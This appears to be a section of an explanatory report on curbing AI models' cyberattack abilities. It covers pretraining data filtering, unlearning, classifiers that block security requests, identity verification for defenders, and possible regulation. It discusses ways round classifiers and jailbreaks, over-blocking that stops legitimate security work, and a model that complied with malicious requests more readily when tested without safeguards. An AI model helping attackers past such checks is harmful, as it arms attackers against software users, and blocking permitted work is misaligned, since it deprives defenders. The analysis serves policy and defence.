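Even if a developer leaves security exercises out of post-training, the model has already been trained on many explanations of how attacks work. The developer could instead remove those explanations from the pre-training data.

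Filtering has worked well for some dangerous biological knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering substantially reduced what models knew about a stand-in for biological threats, with only minor effects on general knowledge. In ordinary use it did about as well as circuit breaking, a method applied after pre-training that disrupts a model's processing when it starts to produce unwanted material. Filtering's main advantage was that the knowledge was harder to restore with further training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites a result that a filtered model with 6.9 billion parameters was ten times as resistant to such training as models with the best safeguards added after pre-training.

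It is much less clear that filtering would work for hacking. *DETER* (2026), a study of suppressing capabilities during pre-training, defines its target as a capability that a model can acquire only from data in a particular domain. Knowledge of a particular virus probably fits that definition, but hacking doesn't if the byproduct claim is true, because a model would learn much of the skill from ordinary programming text.

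To find a length check that fails because a 16-bit number wraps around, a model has to know how many bytes a copy writes and what happens when a number gets too large for its storage. Filtering every explanation of those two facts out of the training data would also make the model worse at programming in C. A filter could more plausibly remove material that few programmers need, such as write-ups on escaping a browser's sandbox. That might slow exploit development while leaving vulnerability discovery mostly intact.

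Security writing is also mixed in with other text. A project's change history may contain thousands of ordinary edits and a few notes about vulnerabilities, so removing the whole document discards useful coding text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* instead filters individual tokens and keeps the rest of the document. *DETER* notes that a stricter filter also removes more of the wanted skills, so it adds a second layer, in which the developer periodically interrupts pre-training to suppress what the model has learned about the target domain from text that got through the filter.

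Filtering pretraining data may remain effective as models get larger. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced performance in the unwanted domain more for larger models than for smaller ones. But the largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading coding model, and couldn't have developed an exploit even without the filter.

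A strong model may also work out techniques that were filtered from its training data. Mythos Preview, for example, exploited one V8 flaw with an unpublished technique. An agent with internet access can also look up what the filter removed, so filtering may do more to keep facts out of a model's memory than to prevent it from using them.

### Removing a skill after training

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge a model already has. The idea attracted attention in 2024 with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge that includes a large set of cyber questions. Its creators used an unlearning method to lower models' scores on those questions towards chance, with little loss of general knowledge.

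That result was encouraging about quiz answers, but it is much weaker evidence about hacking. The models with the most security knowledge aren't always the best at attacking, and the models of 2024 could hardly carry out an attack anyway. After losing the name of a technique, a modern agent could still work out the technique with a debugger.

Later research suggests that unlearning is less durable than it first appeared. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* concludes from earlier studies that a capability in a base model is "extremely hard to remove". Further training often brings back a skill that seemed gone, probably because unlearning had mostly hidden it rather than erased it. This matters most for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can train it further.

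A newer technique tries to make knowledge of a dangerous subject easier to remove. The developer steers that knowledge into a small subset of the model's parameters during training, then deletes those parameters before release. According to the study of protein models, one training run can then produce two models, a full version for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. For hacking, this technique has the same difficulty as filtering. If the skill consists mostly of reading code carefully and trying again after a failure, developers can't confine it to a small part of the model.

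### Blocking requests

Lowering the skill is difficult, so developers rely mainly on classifiers that monitor conversations and block the forbidden requests they detect. This doesn't change the model's coding ability, but users lose access to some of it when a classifier blocks legitimate work.

Anthropic had begun blocking some security requests by early April 2026, shortly before it released Opus 4.7. According to thezvi, that model's classifiers sort requests into three groups. The "prohibited" group covers activities with almost no legitimate use, such as writing ransomware. "High-risk dual use" covers work that defenders also do, such as exploitation, and Anthropic blocks it unless the user has special permission. The third group covers security work where misuse would do less harm and legitimate use is common, and Anthropic allows it for everyone.

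The line between the last two groups is hard to draw. The classifiers on Anthropic's Opus 5 let users search source code for vulnerabilities but block scans of compiled programs, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and exploit writing. Anthropic expected these classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged requests go to Opus 4.8 by default.

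That reduction matters to programmers because, if it held on FrontierBench, where Fable 5's classifiers intervened in 26% of attempts, the intervention rate would fall to about 4%.

The underlying problem is that attackers are rare among the people who ask for help with code. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly stops 1% of the others. Out of a million requests, it would stop 95 from attackers and about 10,000 from everyone else. These numbers are invented, but the same calculation applies to any classifier used to monitor a popular coding tool.

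#### Why source code is on the permitted side

Anthropic says it drew this line because malicious actors are more likely to scan compiled programs. People who maintain software normally have its source code, so they can search that for flaws without the blocked method. An outsider who wants to attack a commercial product often has only the compiled version.

The line is also fairly close to the boundary between ordinary programming and specialist hacking. Reviewing code or fixing a crash requires looking for flaws, so a classifier that blocked this would block a good part of software engineering, but very few ordinary programmers need a working exploit.

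In effect, Anthropic has conceded that it can't keep vulnerability discovery from attackers without also keeping it from programmers. The help page for its *Cyber Verification Program* says that anyone may look for vulnerabilities in "your own source code", but the model usually can't determine who owns the code, since anyone can download an open-source project and claim it as their own. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) similarly says that the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone who wants to fix the flaws or exploit them.

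So the classifiers mainly keep an attacker from using the model to write the exploit. That is a real obstacle, since most flaws are useless without one, but the attacker can still write it by hand or use another company's model.

The line also affects software makers unequally. A company that ships only compiled programs can search its own source code, while its attackers can't easily use Opus 5 to search the product. Open-source maintainers don't have this advantage, because attackers can read their source code too. Money can partly make up for this. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software.

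#### How long a block lasts

A block can last as long as the developer controls access to the model and nobody finds a reliable way past the classifier. Anthropic had found no critical-severity jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards) for Opus 5.5 when it published the model's system card.

But the classifiers matter more as the model's cyber skill grows. In Anthropic's agentic tests without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared, and helped most often with harmless and dual-use security work. Anthropic kept its Opus 5 policy but temporarily set the classifiers to intervene more readily while it worked on reducing false alarms. It had made a similar choice with Fable 5.1, accepting that the classifiers would keep blocking some harmless uses.

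By October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) described the safeguards on its generally available models as conservative enough to "block most cyber work". Blocking therefore hasn't weakened the model's coding ability, but it has become a bigger obstacle for people whose coding involves security.

Users had noticed this early on. In April, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that the researcher Tim Becker had tried to resume several exploit development sessions and got the same error each time. If the classifier flagged something earlier in a conversation, it could reject even a harmless follow-up, so researchers had to start again.

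### Letting defenders through

Developers try to reduce this drawback by checking who the user is. OpenAI began testing Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. The program lifts some restrictions for users who verify their identity, and security teams that need more permissive models can ask for an invitation. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for defensive work.

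Anthropic opened its verification programme to users of Opus 4.7 in April. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security practitioner Helton describes being blocked, applying, and getting approval for dual-use work a few days later. Since October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels, all of which include the Mythos models.

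| Level | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | 25 | None |

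Some activities remain forbidden at every level, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic.

Verification confirms who someone is, but not what they will do or whether their account will be stolen, so Anthropic also imposes security rules. Defense Access requires multi-factor login, which must be phishing-resistant from 15 December 2026. Anthropic also normally logs participants' activity to look for misuse.

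These checks favour established organisations. An individual can get Defense Access with a photo ID, but can't get permission to develop exploits. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar credential needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. A talented volunteer who finds flaws in open-source software may have none of these.

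### What a rule could do

If hacking ability is a byproduct of general coding and agentic skill, a developer can't assume that a model is safe just because nobody trained it to hack. Every strong coding model then needs a cyber test before release, including the cheap ones. A developer that tested only its most expensive models would have missed Sonnet 5.5, a cheap model with roughly the hacking ability of Opus 5.

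Since late 2025, OpenAI has prepared for each new model as if it could reach the company's "High" threshold for cyber capability, roughly the point at which a model could remove important obstacles to large-scale attacks. This means building safeguards for some models that turn out not to need them, but it avoids finding out just before launch that a model needs them. Anthropic also gave a weaker model, Sonnet 5, safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8, even though it attributed Sonnet 5's cyber skills to general ability.

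If hacking ability is a byproduct of coding skill, restraint by one company achieves much less, because other companies that sell coding models don't have to follow it. When OpenAI launched Trusted Access, it expected many providers to offer models with strong cyber skills soon, some of them open-weight. In October 2026, the best open-weight models were about half a year behind the leading models on cyber, and nobody can enforce a classifier on a model that users run on their own machines. Blocking cyber use of the leading models therefore mostly gives defenders a head start.

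A head start is useful only if defenders can fix vulnerabilities quickly. Garrity recorded that maintainers fixed only a small fraction of the findings in the first five months of Project Glasswing. At that pace, a few months' delay would leave most of them unfixed. Paying for more maintainers might do as much good as extending the delay.

Regulators would have more options if the last steps of exploitation needed targeted training. A developer could then leave out that training, and regulators could require developers to disclose when they do it or limit who may use the resulting models. Other developers could still do the training, but building a dangerous model would require a decision that a regulator could ask about.

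A rule against training on "cyber tasks", though, could forbid exercises in patching, which defenders want, and a developer could avoid it by classifying vulnerability research as debugging. A better rule would specify what an exercise may reward. It could allow exercises that reward the model for repairing a crash and ban those that reward it for running its own code on a target. Even then, an inspector would have to see the training exercises, because no one can tell from the finished model what it was trained to do.

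If hacking ability improves even without targeted training but improves faster with it, as the spillover-plus-training claim holds, such a rule would delay the improvement. Opus 5's results suggest the delay could be a few months, though we don't know whether Mythos 5 had the training that Opus 5 lacked.

Evasion may be the easiest skill to withhold. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which argues for giving defenders better access to AI than attackers, pairs offensive skills with defensive ones, including staying hidden with detecting threats. Programmers need neither of these two skills, and most defenders only need to detect threats, so a developer that avoided teaching evasion would probably lose little in coding. It might also keep evasion low for longer than exploit development, because general progress had barely improved evasion by September 2026.

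### The defenders' objection

Defenders object that withholding a skill from attackers also withholds it from the people who fix software. Someone responsible for a hospital's computers may have hundreds of reported flaws and time to fix only a few this week. Working exploits show which flaws are dangerous, whereas models that judge severity from the code alone have tended to overrate it. Attackers may still use a model whose developer imposes no restrictions.

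The objection is weaker for a project like Firefox. Mozilla assumes that any memory error is exploitable and fixes it, so it needs a model that finds flaws and writes patches. Opus 5's classifiers allow both. The restrictions most hurt people who run software they can't repair themselves and have to decide which updates are urgent.

Whether a developer can satisfy both groups again depends on where the skill comes from. OpenAI gives separate versions of its models extra security training and reserves them for vetted users. This keeps whatever the extra training adds, which for GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly better exploit development, out of the general version. It can't keep out skill that comes with coding ability, so for that skill the developer has to rely on the classifier and on checking who is asking.
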